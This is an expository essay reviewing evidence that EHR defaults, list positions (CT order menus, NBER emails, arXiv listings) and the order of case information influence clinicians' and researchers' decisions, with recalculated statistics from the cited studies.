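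The tick is the best explanation for most of the fall, because a general campaign against unnecessary monitoring would probably have affected all three order sets. The decision seems to have depended on the tick for more than half of the patients. If the patients before and after the change were alike, physicians had been monitoring many who did not need it, or they stopped monitoring many who did, or both. Rubins and colleagues could not tell which, because they were unable to assess the effect on patients' care or safety.

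Another way to rule out a trend is to change the default back. After a transfusion of platelets, the blood cells that help with clotting, a blood count shows whether the treatment worked. One hospital ticked the order for this count in advance and later unticked it. According to *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, physicians ordered the count for 7% of patients before the change, 59.4% while the order was ticked and 7.5% after the reversal. An outside influence could explain this only if it appeared and disappeared on the same dates as the tick.

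The return to 7.5% also suggests that the physicians had not come to see the blood count as necessary. In Memphis, however, surgical residents seem to have kept prescribing about as many tablets after their default disappeared. This may be because they still had to enter a number and already had a familiar one in mind, whereas physicians using the unticked transfusion screen did not have to think about a blood count.

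*Change in Default Prescription Length and Statin Prescribing Behavior* compares prescriptions for statins, which lower cholesterol, with prescriptions for levothyroxine, a thyroid drug used as the control. After a health system made 90 days the default supply for statins, the share of statin prescriptions for 90 days rose 21 points, from 70.7% to 91.7%. The adjusted increase relative to levothyroxine was 20.3 points, so almost none of the rise was due to a general move towards longer prescriptions.

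Before this change, patients who were Black or Hispanic, were insured by Medicaid (the US programme for people on low incomes) or lived in poorer areas were less likely to get 90 days' supply. Afterwards, these differences disappeared except for Hispanic patients, whose gap with non-Hispanic white patients narrowed from 19.9 to 6.9 percentage points. If physicians had been giving some groups shorter prescriptions for medical reasons, they should have kept doing so by overriding the default. Mostly they did not, which suggests that the earlier differences had little to do with medical need.

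### Did seniority protect anyone?

The Memphis study has the most detailed breakdown by role. The table shows how the number of tablets per prescription changed after the hospital removed the default of 20.

| | Emergency medicine | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Attendings | −4.9 | −5.3 |
| Residents | −5.1 | −0.3 |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | −6.3 | −0.2 |

In emergency medicine, the margins of error are wide enough that the three groups may have responded equally. In surgery, the most senior physicians responded and the others barely did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if experience protected people from defaults.

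A default may have influenced prescribers even if they change little when it is removed. The surgical residents may have kept typing 20 out of habit, as Lord and colleagues suspect, since surgical attendings treated similar patients and did cut their quantities. Introducing a new default for prescribers who have never seen the old one would be a cleaner test.

Johnson and colleagues found a different pattern in the emergency department at UCSF, which announced a cut in its default from 20 tablets to 12. The average prescription fell by 1.2 tablets among physicians, 2.3 among nurse practitioners and 2.8 among physician assistants. Physicians had less room to cut because they were already averaging 12.2 tablets under the old default, compared with 16.5 for nurse practitioners and 14.8 for physician assistants. Their smaller drop therefore does not by itself show that medical training protected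 them from the default's influence. They may have been resisting the old default all along, or they may have treated different injuries. Johnson and colleagues did not separate residents from attendings, so their results cannot show whether seniority mattered among physicians.

A few clinicians can also have a large effect on a group's average. After the change at UCSF, nurse practitioners still averaged 14.2 tablets, mainly because a few of them prescribed far more than the default. About half of the studies that Last and colleagues reviewed did not report how many clinicians took part, so readers cannot tell whether most clinicians changed a little or a few changed a lot.

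### How the effects compare with those of randomised trials

Dividing the change in the average opioid prescription by the change in the default gives a rough way to compare the studies. Chiu and colleagues found that the average fell by 5.2 tablets when the default fell by 18, a ratio of 0.29. At UCSF, the average fell by two tablets when the default fell by eight, a ratio of 0.25. The randomised trial in California had a main estimate of 0.19 and a lower estimate of 0.08. The before-and-after ratios are about a third to a half larger than the trial's main estimate and more than three times its lower one.

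We would expect some of this difference if prescriptions were shrinking anyway, as they were at the control sites in the Bronx trial by Bachhuber and colleagues. The settings also differed, since Chiu and colleagues studied surgery while the California trial took place in emergency departments.

A falling trend cannot explain the very large effects on yes-or-no orders. The shift was 58 points for telemetry and 52 for platelet counts, compared with 27 in the randomised trial of palliative care referrals and 19 in the trial of imaging during radiotherapy. The telemetry study had controls and the platelet study had a reversal, so the kind of decision probably explains more of the difference than the quality of the design. A physician may give less thought to a routine blood count than to a palliative care referral. The palliative care figure also counts only completed consultations.

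### What the reviews add

Last and colleagues (2021) pooled 39 studies that tested 48 nudges on clinicians. A nudge changes how choices are presented but forbids none of them and leaves financial incentives largely unchanged. Thirty-three of the nudges produced a statistically significant improvement. The paper gives this as 73%, but 33 out of 48 is 69%.

The review counted significant results because the studies were too varied to average. This method, vote counting, gives a tiny effect and a huge one the same weight, and it treats a small trial that missed a real effect as a failure. The tally also depends on which outcome the reviewers choose. Delgado and colleagues found that a default of 10 opioid tablets raised the share of prescriptions for exactly 10 by 27.8 percentage points, and the review counts this as a success although the mean number of tablets did not change. It also counts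 as a success a default of 15 pills that made prescriptions for 15 more common without reducing the total.

The table sorts the 48 nudges by type. The final column shows how many of each type were tested by random assignment, counted from the study designs that Last and colleagues list.

| Type of nudge | Significant improvement | Tested by random assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a default | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
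| Making a choice easier or prompting one | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Framing information, often by comparison with peers | 14 of 22 | 11 of 22 |
| Asking for a commitment | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Providing information | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Combinations | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Defaults rank highest and plain information lowest, but researchers used randomised tests for all four information nudges and only one of the six defaults. Across all types, 9 of the 20 nudges tested with randomisation succeeded, compared with 24 of the 28 tested without it. The ranking may therefore partly reflect how strict the tests were.

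Framing is the only type of nudge with enough randomised and non-randomised tests to compare. Framing nudges succeeded in 6 of 11 randomised tests and 8 of 11 non-randomised ones, a gap that could be due to chance. The type of nudge may therefore account for much of the overall difference between the two kinds of test. Evidence from outside the review, whose search ended in April 2020, also supports the good record of defaults. The later randomised trials in the Bronx, in the palliative care services of 11 hospitals and in Tennessee's cancer clinics all found that defaults changed what clinicians did.

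Such rankings also depend on how reviewers classify each nudge. Last and colleagues place the "dispense as written" checkbox among the nudges that make a choice easier, although it works as a default. Reclassifying it would give defaults seven successes out of seven. Reviewers can even reach opposite conclusions by sorting nudges differently. Yoong, Hall and colleagues (2020), in *Nudge strategies to improve healthcare providers’ implementation of evidence-based guidelines*, covered only randomised trials already included in Cochrane reviews, which summarise medical evidence. They found that "priming" was the most effective type, but by Last and colleagues' account this category included reminders and feedback on past performance as well as subtle cues.

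Other reviews also favour defaults. In *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, all nine changes of default improved the outcome the hospitals were targeting, and the effect persisted in the three studies that collected data for a year or more. However, the reviewers judged several of the studies to be at serious risk of bias. Six of the eight articles on default order sets in *Experiences and Outcomes of Using e-Prescribing for Opioids* reported lower opioid doses.

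The record of nine out of nine studies finding an effect may partly reflect publication bias. A hospital that changes a screen and sees no effect has little reason to write a paper about it, and journals may be less likely to publish one. This can make effects look larger than they are, even when every published study was reported honestly.

Suppose that removing a default cuts the average prescription by one tablet, and that each hospital's estimate of this effect has a standard error of one tablet. An estimate must then reach about two tablets to be statistically significant. By chance, roughly one hospital in six would get an estimate that large, and those estimates would average about 2.5 tablets. If only those hospitals published, the literature would look consistent but would overstate the effect by a factor of about 2.5.

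Of the 15 null results in the review by Last and colleagues, 11 came from randomised comparisons, which take enough planning and money that researchers have reason to publish whatever they find. Most of the review's evidence on defaults comes from quick before-and-after studies of a hospital's own screen, which are much easier to abandon. The null results, which Last and colleagues find somewhat reassuring, are therefore limited evidence that few such studies went unpublished. One team in one health system produced 31% of the reviewed studies, so similar results from elsewhere would add more to the evidence than their number suggests.

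Recent reviewers are more cautious. *Enhancing goals of care discussions*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found that nudges multiplied by 3.3 the odds that clinicians recorded a conversation about what a seriously ill patient wanted from treatment. If clinicians recorded such conversations for 20% of patients without nudges, they would record them for about 45% with nudges. The reviewers warn that the true effect may be smaller because many of the studies were at risk of bias. *A critical review of clinician-directed nudges* (Last, Beidas and colleagues, 2024) is also less optimistic than the 2021 review, which had the same first author. It describes the benefits as modest and limited to some contexts, and warns that nudges can backfire, particularly when they are alerts.

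### Nudges that failed

None of the 15 unsuccessful nudges in the 2021 review preselected the order that the researchers wanted. In 14 of them, a clinician who ignored the message or prompt would go on as before. Sedrak and colleagues, for example, chose 60 laboratory tests and displayed the prices of a random half on the order screen, without making those tests any harder to order. Across almost 99,000 patients, clinicians ordered them about as often as they would have without the prices.

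In a trial by Szilagyi and colleagues, some practices prompted staff to offer vaccines to adolescents, but their vaccination rates did not clearly differ from those at the other practices. Clinicians who receive many alerts may stop reading them, and a reminder does not help a clinician who already knows the vaccine is due.

A nudge may also have less effect when it doesn't reach physicians at the moment they decide. In a trial with 2,900 Swiss primary care physicians, Hemkens and colleagues sent one group feedback on their antibiotic prescribing by post and online. Prescribing barely differed between physicians who received the feedback and those who did not. The physicians had to remember the feedback later, with a patient in front of them who might be hoping for antibiotics.

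Feedback and information can sometimes work. Meeker and colleagues asked clinicians in 47 practices to type a justification whenever they prescribed an antibiotic that seemed inappropriate, and the rate of such prescriptions fell by an estimated 7 percentage points more than in the control group. Persell and colleagues tried the same request at a single clinic and found no clear effect. Their estimate was compatible with both a large benefit and a large harm, so the smaller trial may have missed an effect.

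Inappropriate prescribing fell in every group in Persell and colleagues' trial, including the clinicians who received no nudge, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have made all the nudges look successful.

In the remaining failure, studied by Zwank and colleagues, an emergency department replaced its default of 15 opioid tablets with a blank box. The average prescription went from 15.3 tablets to 15.8, whereas the averages in Wisconsin and Memphis fell. Lord and colleagues suggest that the results differed because this department's original default was lower. If physicians average about 15 tablets without a default, removing a default of 20 will lower the average, but removing a default of 15 will not.

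Even so, the default of 15 tablets had probably influenced the physicians. After it was removed, the standard deviation of the quantities rose from 5.3 tablets to 7.3, so the default may have been raising some prescriptions and lowering others.

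## Accidental positions in lists that experts use

A list with no default still has to put one option first, and the order is often alphabetical or chronological. Such lists are useful to researchers because an option that comes first by chance should be no better than the ones below it.

### A space before a slash

Physicians at UCSF ordered CT scans from a searchable alphabetical list. "CT abdomen" came before "CT abdomen/pelvis", so the first three options were scans of the abdomen alone. Physicians who needed both regions scanned often picked one of these. Billing rules then required them to change the request before the scan, and an outpatient whose insurer had approved only the abdomen might have to come back another day.

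Mongan, Neinstein and colleagues report in *Computerized Provider Order Entry (CPOE) as a Cause of Errors in Imaging* that when radiologists asked physicians why they had requested a CT scan of the abdomen alone, most thought they had requested the pelvis too. These physicians had made the right medical decision but clicked on the wrong line. Teaching them when to scan the pelvis would not have helped much, and the team feared that busy physicians would click through a warning without reading it. Instead, the team added a space before the slash in "CT abdomen/pelvis", which made the software sort that option to the top of the list.

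The change took about three hours of staff time. In *Behavioral “nudges” in the electronic health record to reduce waste and misuse*, Grouse, Waung and colleagues (2023) found that the share of abdomen and pelvis scans that had started as requests for the abdomen alone fell from 10.1% (523 of 5,198) before the change to 4.6% (237 of 5,192) afterwards.

The team forgot to update the emergency department's list, which made the department an accidental control group. The error rate there did not clearly change for 120 days, while errors fell by 70% for inpatients and 50% for outpatients over the 180 days after the change, so a hospital-wide trend is unlikely to explain the drop. Errors in the emergency department fell when it received the renamed order. But Mongan and colleagues report that the department also revised its tick-box order sets at about that time, so its later improvement is weak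 evidence for the effect of the space.

These figures cover only one kind of mistake. A physician who wants only the abdomen scanned may now pick the top line and have the patient's pelvis scanned unnecessarily. Grouse and colleagues could not check how often this happened.

Alphabetical order caused a similar problem with blood tests for phenytoin, an epilepsy drug. The "free phenytoin" test, which is slow, expensive and rarely necessary, came before "total phenytoin" in the list. UCSF combined the two in one panel, with the total test preselected and a note on when to order the free test. The total test's share of orders rose from 92% to 100%. The effects of position, the default and the note can't be separated in this result, and 100% may be too high, since a few patients need the free test.

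### The first paper in the economists' email

Unlike the UCSF physicians, who knew which scan they wanted, economists looking through a list of new papers usually have no particular one in mind, so a paper's position can have more influence on what they read. Every Monday, the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research organisation, emails a list of its new working papers to more than 23,000 subscribers. Until September 2015, the list followed the papers' serial numbers, which depended on when each paper had passed the staff's checks. The employee who compiled the list said that nobody tried to influence a paper's place and that no author had ever asked her about it.

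*It's Good to Be First* (Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues, 2017) compared papers that appeared in the same week's email. It measured views and downloads for 2,110 papers from 2013 and 2014, and citations for 2,018 papers from 2012 and 2013. Papers listed first were no more likely than others to have a highly cited author, but they received 33% more views, about 30% more downloads and 27% more citations.

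These percentages are slightly too low. The researchers modelled the logarithm of each count, and first place added 0.328 to the logarithm of views. They read this as a 33% increase, but e^0.328 is 1.39, so the increase is 39%. The same conversion gives 34% for downloads and 31% for citations. The citation estimate is much less certain than the other two, with a confidence interval from about 1% to 69%.

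To explain the advantage, Feenberg and colleagues considered several ways of reading the email. If readers look at every title and open whatever seems worthwhile, the order should have no effect. If they work down from the top until they have found enough to read or get tired, attention should decline gradually. Skimmers, who expect to be interrupted at any moment, would give most of their attention to a few prominent places, such as the first and the last.

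The researchers favour skimming as the explanation. Views fell by about 1% with each place down the list, which is far too gradual to explain the jump for the first paper. The last paper also received about 18% more views and 25% more downloads than this decline would predict.

They then checked whether the advantage of first place varied as it would if readers were skimming. The table shows the effect of first place on views, converted from log views.

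| Readers or lists | Extra views for the first paper |
|---|---|
| All readers | 40% |
| Readers with university (.edu) addresses | 32% |
| Lists of more than 20 papers | 48% |
| Shorter lists | 34% |
| July and August | 29% |
| Rest of the year | 45% |

People who skim a list should rely more on its prominent places when it is long, and less in summer, when academics may have more time. Both differences go in the expected direction but are small enough to be due to chance. The first paper would also benefit more from a long list if readers tired as they read down it. Feenberg and colleagues acknowledge that neither their study nor earlier ones clearly separate these explanations. The result for university readers is more informative about expertise, because they are the most likely to read the papers professionally. The advantage of a prominent place was only slightly smaller among them.

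### Lists that researchers shuffled themselves

A stronger test comes from email alerts about new papers in RePEc, a database of economics research. An algorithm and a volunteer editor normally order the papers, with the aim of putting the most interesting first. Over five months, Harris, Novarese and Wilson (*Being in the Right Place*, 2018) shuffled the papers in about a third of the alerts, chosen at random, without telling the subscribers.

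The top paper received 57% more downloads than the average paper in the ordinary alerts and 42% more in the shuffled ones. So about a quarter of its usual advantage came from the editors putting better papers first, and the rest came from its position.

Some readers may have started at the top because they expected to find the best papers there. This was sensible, since the alerts normally listed papers in order of estimated interest and readers couldn't know that this one was shuffled. But readers who trusted the order completely would have downloaded the last paper least. In the shuffled alerts, it received 23% more downloads than average, and clearly more than the paper just above it.

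The last paper's advantage might have come from a separate group of people who read upwards. Harris and colleagues checked this using the time of each download. When readers downloaded several papers from one list, they worked steadily upwards on only 3% to 6% of occasions and moved both up and down on 27% to 30%. An estimated 72% of readers favoured both ends of the list, which is better explained by the ends standing out than by two groups reading in opposite directions.

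### Separating luck from ambition in physics

Authors had no practical way to influence their position in the economists' lists, but they could on arXiv, an online archive where physicists post papers, often before journals publish them. In the early 2000s, arXiv announced new papers each weekday, roughly in order of arrival, so papers that arrived just after the 4 p.m. deadline appeared at or near the top of the next day's list. Astrophysicists submitted five times as many papers in the first ten minutes after the deadline as in any ten-minute period outside the first half hour. The top was worth competing for because a day's astrophysics list averaged 30 papers with full abstracts, and a typical window showed only the first two.

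Dietrich (2007), in *The Importance of Being First*, found that astrophysics papers listed first averaged 89.8 citations, compared with 44.6 for those listed 10th to 40th. He suggested that more people might see the top papers, that authors might push their best work to the top, or that the submission deadline might favour Americans, whose papers already attracted more citations. Europeans had to submit well outside working hours to reach the top, but their top papers showed the same advantage, so geography could not be the whole explanation. He could not separate the other two explanations without the original submission times.

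His averages also left out most of the papers, both the rarely cited ones and a few with exceptionally many citations. Haque and Ginsparg (2009) therefore compared medians across the full range of papers. They had submission times for 23,165 astrophysics papers from 2002 to 2004 and counted citations as of August 2008.

The researchers classed papers that arrived within ten minutes after the deadline as early, and assumed that most of these authors were aiming for the top of the list. They classed papers that arrived more than 30 minutes after the deadline as not early, and excluded those in between from this comparison because the authors' intentions were unclear. A paper that was not early could still come first if few people had submitted early that day, or if the administrators had removed a paper above it. In total, 510 early papers and 147 papers that were not early came first.

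The early papers had a median of 20 citations, compared with 9 for the others, so ambitious authors were fairly good at recognising their best work. But papers that came first by accident also did well. The table shows how far citations of papers in first place exceeded the median for papers lower down, in astrophysics and two branches of particle physics.

| Field | Citations, all first papers | Citations, accidental first papers | Early downloads, all first papers | Early downloads, accidental first papers |
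|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | 83% | 44% | 82% | 53% |
| Particle physics, highly theoretical | 50% | 38% | 61% | 44% |
| Particle physics, closer to experiment | 100% | 71% | 58% | 46% |

In astrophysics, the 44% increase is about four extra citations on a base of nine, but this estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 147 papers. Combining all the papers that landed in the top three places by accident gives a more reliable result. Their median was 12 citations, compared with 9 for papers in places 10 to 40.

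Accidental positions are not entirely random. Some of these papers came first because few others had arrived early, and a quiet day may also have meant less competition for readers. The time of submission also depends on where authors live. Haque and Ginsparg (2010) compared papers by continent in *Last but not Least*. In highly theoretical particle physics, European papers had a median of 12 citations in accidental first place and 8 in the middle of the list. For North American papers, the medians were 12 and 11. Most of the advantage in that field therefore came from Europeans submitting late in the evening or at night, and the researchers wondered whether people who work such hours write more influential papers. In the other branch of particle physics, papers from both continents showed a clear advantage.

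The 2010 paper also found an advantage at the bottom of the lists. In the branch of particle physics closer to experiment, papers in last place had a median of 12 citations, the same as papers that came first by accident and twice as many as those in the middle. The highly theoretical branch showed a similar pattern, but the effect was weaker in astrophysics. The last papers may have benefited partly because roughly a fifth of the particle physicists who read the lists on the website used a page that showed each day's papers in reverse order, so they saw the last paper first. Other readers may have paid more attention again as they neared the end.

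To explain why one day's position still matters years later, Haque and Ginsparg suggest that extra readers in the first days lead to a few early citations, which bring in more readers and then more citations. They did not test this directly, but they cite a comparable case from journalism, in which research that a newspaper covered went on to collect more citations. During a strike, the newspaper still prepared its stories but did not distribute them, and the research in those stories gained no such advantage.

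### Attention and judgment

These findings don't show that experts think better of a paper because it came first. In the economists' email, first place raised views and downloads by about the same proportion, as we would expect if position brought more people to the abstract and they then judged it as they would any other. A higher citation count also doesn't mean that researchers cited a bad paper, since they may have had several equally suitable ones to choose from and cited the one they had seen. Similarly, the UCSF physicians meant to order the right scan but selected the wrong one on the screen. Researchers have used written cases to test the separate question of whether the order of the facts within a single case can change an expert's judgment.

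Still, the extra attention a paper gets from its place in a list can later distort judgments about its author. Universities use citation counts when they decide whom to promote, and a committee comparing two economists' counts can't tell whose papers happened to be listed first.

### Does shuffling the list help?

The NBER responded to the findings by listing the papers in a separate random order for each subscriber from September 2015, as Quartz's *Data-shamed, economists are turning an influential email into an experiment about bias* reported. If all 23,000 subscribers received the same 20 papers, each paper would come first in about 1,150 emails. This is fair to authors, but each reader may still open the first paper and overlook a better one in the middle.

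Dietrich had argued against randomising arXiv's lists for two reasons. If everyone saw the same shuffled list, some paper would still be first and gain from it, though giving each reader a separate order would solve this. Shuffling would also discard useful information if the top papers attract more citations because their authors correctly promoted their best work. The early astrophysics papers had more than twice the median citations of the others, which gives this second objection some support.

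Shorter lists would reduce the advantage of being at the top without hiding that information. In January 2009 arXiv divided astrophysics into six sections, though the larger ones still averaged more than ten new papers a day. Haque and Ginsparg prefer to sort the list by each reader's interests, so that readers in a field no longer all see the same paper first.

Shuffling the CT list would be a mistake because most physicians who opened it wanted the same scan. A random order would often have put a different scan first, and it would have kept physicians from learning where to find the one they wanted.

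## Experiments with physicians on written cases

A badly ordered menu can make a physician request the wrong scan without changing her judgment of the patient. Researchers test whether presentation also changes that judgment by using vignette experiments, in which participants judge a written case and the researchers vary some feature of it at random. All the physicians read about the same imaginary patient, so differences between patients cannot explain differences in their answers.

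### One urinary infection, two orders

For *Clinical Diagnosis and the Order of Information* (1998), Bergus, Chapman and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 400 randomly selected family physicians and got usable answers from 315. The case was a young woman with sudden pain when urinating. Her history and physical examination pointed to a urinary tract infection, but her laboratory results did not. One group read the laboratory results last, and the other read them first. After each piece of information, the physicians estimated the probability of an infection.

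The two groups gave nearly equal estimates, 67.4% and 67.8%, when they knew only the patient's complaint. After both had read the same facts, those who read the laboratory results last put the probability at 50.9% on average, and those who read the history and examination last put it at 59.1%. A gap this large would arise by chance about three times in 100. Each group gave more weight to what it had read most recently, which is called a recency effect.

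The order of the findings should not matter under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability. The rule works with odds, so a probability of 75% becomes odds of 3 to 1. Each finding multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the finding is among patients with the disease than among those without it, and multiplying by two ratios gives the same result in either order. If the two findings give overlapping information, the ratio for the later one depends on the earlier one, but their combined ratio is still the same in either order.

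Converting the group averages to odds shows how much weight each group gave to the evidence as a whole.

| | Laboratory results last | History and examination last |
|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 67.4% | 67.8% |
| Odds at the start | 2.067 | 2.106 |
| Probability at the end | 50.9% | 59.1% |
| Odds at the end | 1.037 | 1.445 |
| Combined likelihood ratio (end ÷ start) | 0.50 | 0.69 |

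The same evidence halved physicians' estimated odds of an infection in one order and cut them by less than a third in the other. These ratios are approximate because they come from converting the average estimate to odds, rather than converting each physician's answer and then averaging. But Bergus and colleagues also compared the ratios for the separate pieces of information, and found that physicians who read the history and examination first gave them less weight.

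A gap of eight points matters to the patient if the physician's threshold for treatment falls between the two groups' average answers. A physician who prescribes antibiotics when the probability of infection exceeds 55% would treat at one group's average but not at the other's, while one with a threshold of 30% would treat at both.

*Clinical reasoning about new symptoms despite preexisting disease* (1995) reports an earlier experiment by the same team, which found a larger disagreement. Family physicians read about a patient with an existing disease who had developed new symptoms. One group read the past medical history first, and the other read it last. The groups came to markedly different conclusions about the most likely diagnosis, and the group that read the history first considered the history much less important.

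However, both groups of physicians in that experiment went wrong mainly in judging how likely the disease was before any tests, which was a bigger problem than the order of the information. They were better at judging how accurate the tests were and at revising their opinions once they had the results. A standard order for presenting cases would make physicians more consistent with one another, but it would not correct a poor starting estimate.

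### Why later evidence can count for more

Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model, which researchers have also tested on auditors, offers an explanation for recency. It treats a belief as a number *B* between 0 and 1, and gives each piece of evidence a strength *s*, also between 0 and 1. Negative evidence lowers the belief in proportion to its current level:

new belief = *B* − *s* × *B*

Positive evidence raises the belief in proportion to the room left above it:

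new belief = *B* + *s* × (1 − *B*)

Suppose a physician's belief starts at 0.5 and she reads one positive and one negative finding, each with a strength of 0.6. If the positive finding comes first, her belief rises by 0.6 × 0.5 to 0.8. The negative finding then lowers it in proportion to its current level, by 0.6 × 0.8, to 0.32. In the opposite order, the negative finding lowers her belief from 0.5 to 0.2. The positive finding then raises it in proportion to its distance from 1, by 0.6 × 0.8, to 0.68.

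The two final beliefs differ by 0.36, the product of the two strengths (0.6 × 0.6), whatever the starting belief. Order effects should therefore be larger when the conflicting evidence is stronger.

The order has no effect when the findings are all positive or all negative. Each positive finding reduces the gap between the belief and 1 by a fixed share. If the belief starts at 0.5, two positive findings with strengths of 0.6 and 0.3 reduce the gap from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.14, so the belief ends at 0.86 whichever comes first. Each negative finding similarly reduces the belief itself by a fixed share.

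The urinary infection case had conflicting evidence, and the model can reproduce its results. If the history and examination have a strength of 0.25 and the laboratory results a strength of 0.33, a starting belief of 67.6% ends at about 51% when the history and examination come first and 59% when the laboratory results come first. The model also explains why the history and examination carried less weight when they came first. They add eight points to a belief of 68%, but 14 points to a belief that the laboratory results have already lowered to 45%.

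This is weak support for the model, because almost any model with two adjustable strengths can match two results. The physicians' estimates halfway through would be a stricter test. With these strengths, those estimates should average about 76% among physicians who had read only the history and examination, and about 45% among those who had read only the laboratory results.

### Misleading details at the beginning

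In this form, the model always gives more weight to the last piece of conflicting evidence, but some experiments suggest that the first piece can carry more weight instead. These experiments use cases with a detail that strongly suggests the wrong disease. One describes a man with cirrhosis of the liver who had an operation for prostate cancer five years earlier. A physician who focuses on the cancer may conclude that it has come back.

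Mason, Locke and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?*, describe an experiment in which 72 physicians read cases with a misleading detail at the beginning, at the end or not at all. In complex cases, the detail reduced diagnostic accuracy when it came at the beginning but had no clear effect when it came at the end. This does not establish that the early position is worse, because the late detail may also have reduced accuracy by an amount too small for the experiment to detect. Testing for a difference requires comparing the two positions directly.

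Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, made that comparison with 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates. Each student diagnosed 12 cases, four with the misleading detail at the beginning, four with it at the end and four without it. Two judges scored each diagnosis 1 if correct, 0.5 if partly correct and 0 if wrong.

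| | No misleading detail | Detail at the beginning | Detail at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Share of diagnoses that matched the misleading detail | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Reading time per word (seconds) | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.46 |

The misleading detail clearly did harm in both positions. It made the wrong diagnosis it suggested about two and a half times as common, which the paper understates as an increase of around 60%. The harm looked worse when the detail came first, but the differences between the two positions in accuracy and in the rate of that wrong diagnosis were not statistically significant.

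The students spent about a tenth less time per word when the misleading detail came at the beginning, mostly because they read the history and physical examination faster. Al Essa and colleagues take this as a sign of premature closure, in which a person settles on a diagnosis early and pays little attention to the rest. They acknowledge that students who kept reading only to confirm their first idea might also have read faster. In either case, the early detail would have changed how the students handled later evidence, an effect that the belief-adjustment model leaves out.

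The way the researchers asked for answers may explain why recency appeared in one kind of experiment and a possible primacy effect in the other. The family physicians had to give a new estimate after each piece of information, so they could hardly ignore the later ones. The students gave a single diagnosis at the end. The researchers also told them to imagine a busy emergency room and work quickly because "the first impression is often correct", which may have encouraged them to stop early.

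The students' results are weak evidence about experts, because the students scored only 0.27 even without a misleading detail. Al Essa and colleagues think this lack of knowledge makes people easy to mislead. They cite their own earlier studies, in which physicians who knew the findings that distinguish similar diseases did not show such biases. If this explanation is right, knowledge of the particular diseases should protect a physician more than seniority does.

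### Two experiments in which order made no difference

Tio, Carvalho Filho and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Information Presentation Order on Residents' Diagnostic Accuracy*, found that order did not matter, although they had expected it to. They gave 12 ambiguous cases of chest pain, based on real emergency patients, to 52 cardiology residents in the Netherlands. One group saw the electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) before the patient's history, and the other saw the history first. The residents gave a diagnosis after each step.

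Halfway through, participants who began with the electrocardiogram had an average accuracy of 0.49, compared with 0.73 for those who began with the history, which was evidently more informative about the diagnosis. Once both groups had all the information, their accuracy was almost the same, at 0.74 and 0.75. The margin of error on that difference is about 0.07 either way, so the experiment could have missed a small effect on average accuracy but probably not a large one.

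The order did affect how long the residents took. They spent 64 seconds on the electrocardiogram when they saw it first and 40 seconds when they already knew the history. Residents who spent longer on the second piece of information also improved their diagnoses more, and Tio and colleagues suggest that taking time over the history may help to prevent errors. But that correlation combines both groups. The residents who saw the history second took longer over the second step and had more to gain from it, so the correlation could arise even if extra time helped nobody.

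This null result is compatible with the recency effect among family physicians. Tio and colleagues scored only the diagnosis, and a change of eight points in the probability of a disease will often leave the most likely diagnosis unchanged. The belief-adjustment model also predicts an order effect only when the history and the electrocardiogram conflict. Finally, opposite effects in different cases could have cancelled out in the average over the 12 cases.

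van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues (2012), in *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them*, varied the order of whole cases. They gave 38 residents in internal medicine eight cases, each headed by a suggested diagnosis, and 75 seconds to agree or disagree with it. Half of the residents saw four correct suggestions followed by four wrong ones, and the other half saw the wrong ones first. The researchers expected a run of good suggestions to make residents too trusting and a run of bad ones to make them too suspicious. Neither effect appeared, though four cases may be too few to build up much trust.

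The suggestions themselves seem to have influenced the residents in both groups. In a pilot study, 15 other physicians diagnosed the same cases without suggestions and got 82% right on the four cases that later carried wrong suggestions. Physicians who can make the correct diagnosis should also be able to reject a wrong one, but the residents in the main experiment accepted 52% of the wrong suggestions according to the paper, or about 41% according to the scores it reports. Both figures are well above the 18% that the pilot study would lead us to expect, although the pilot group was small.

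We can think of such a suggestion as an anchor, whether it comes from an ambulance crew, a family doctor or an AI system. Accepting it is often reasonable, because most suggestions from colleagues are probably correct. In this experiment only half of the suggestions were correct, and the residents could not have known that in advance.

### Grouping the options on a menu

Menus can also offer the same options but group them differently. Tannenbaum, Doctor and colleagues (2015), in *Nudging Physician Prescription Decisions by Partitioning the Order Set*, tested this with 84 primary care clinicians around Chicago, about half of those invited. The clinicians chose treatments for seven patients with respiratory infections. When a patient did not need antibiotics, one version of the menu listed each over-the-counter medicine separately and grouped the prescription drugs, and the other did the reverse.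 For patients who did need antibiotics, the researchers grouped either the broad-spectrum drugs, which kill many kinds of bacteria, or the narrow-spectrum ones.

The clinicians chose the more aggressive treatments 11.5 percentage points less often when the menu grouped them than when it listed them separately. The confidence interval runs from 2.9 to 20.1 points, so the true effect may be small or quite large. Grouping may have this effect because a drug with its own line is easier to notice, or because clinicians take a long list of individual medicines as a sign that these are the usual treatments.

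Traeger and colleagues (2019) soon tried to extend this result to back pain in *Effect of two behavioural 'nudging' interventions on management decisions*. They gave 120 Australian general practitioners (GPs) four cases, each with six options. Guidelines recommend three of the options, and the other three were of low value, such as unnecessary scans. The GPs could choose up to three. The researchers tested two changes to an ordinary vertical list. One placed the low-value options side by side in a row, and the other hid them until the GP clicked to see more. Each GP saw the ordinary list, a list with one of the changes, or a list with both changes.

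Arranging the low-value options in a row made no clear difference (odds ratio 1.08, confidence interval 0.72 to 1.64). GPs with the ordinary list chose a low-value option in 42.5% of cases, so the lower end of that interval would mean a reduction of about eight percentage points, and the true effect could still lie in the lower part of the Chicago range. Soon and colleagues also point out that GPs may have firmer views about scans for back pain than about which antibiotic to choose, and that the low-value options in the study formed a less natural group than broad-spectrum antibiotics do.

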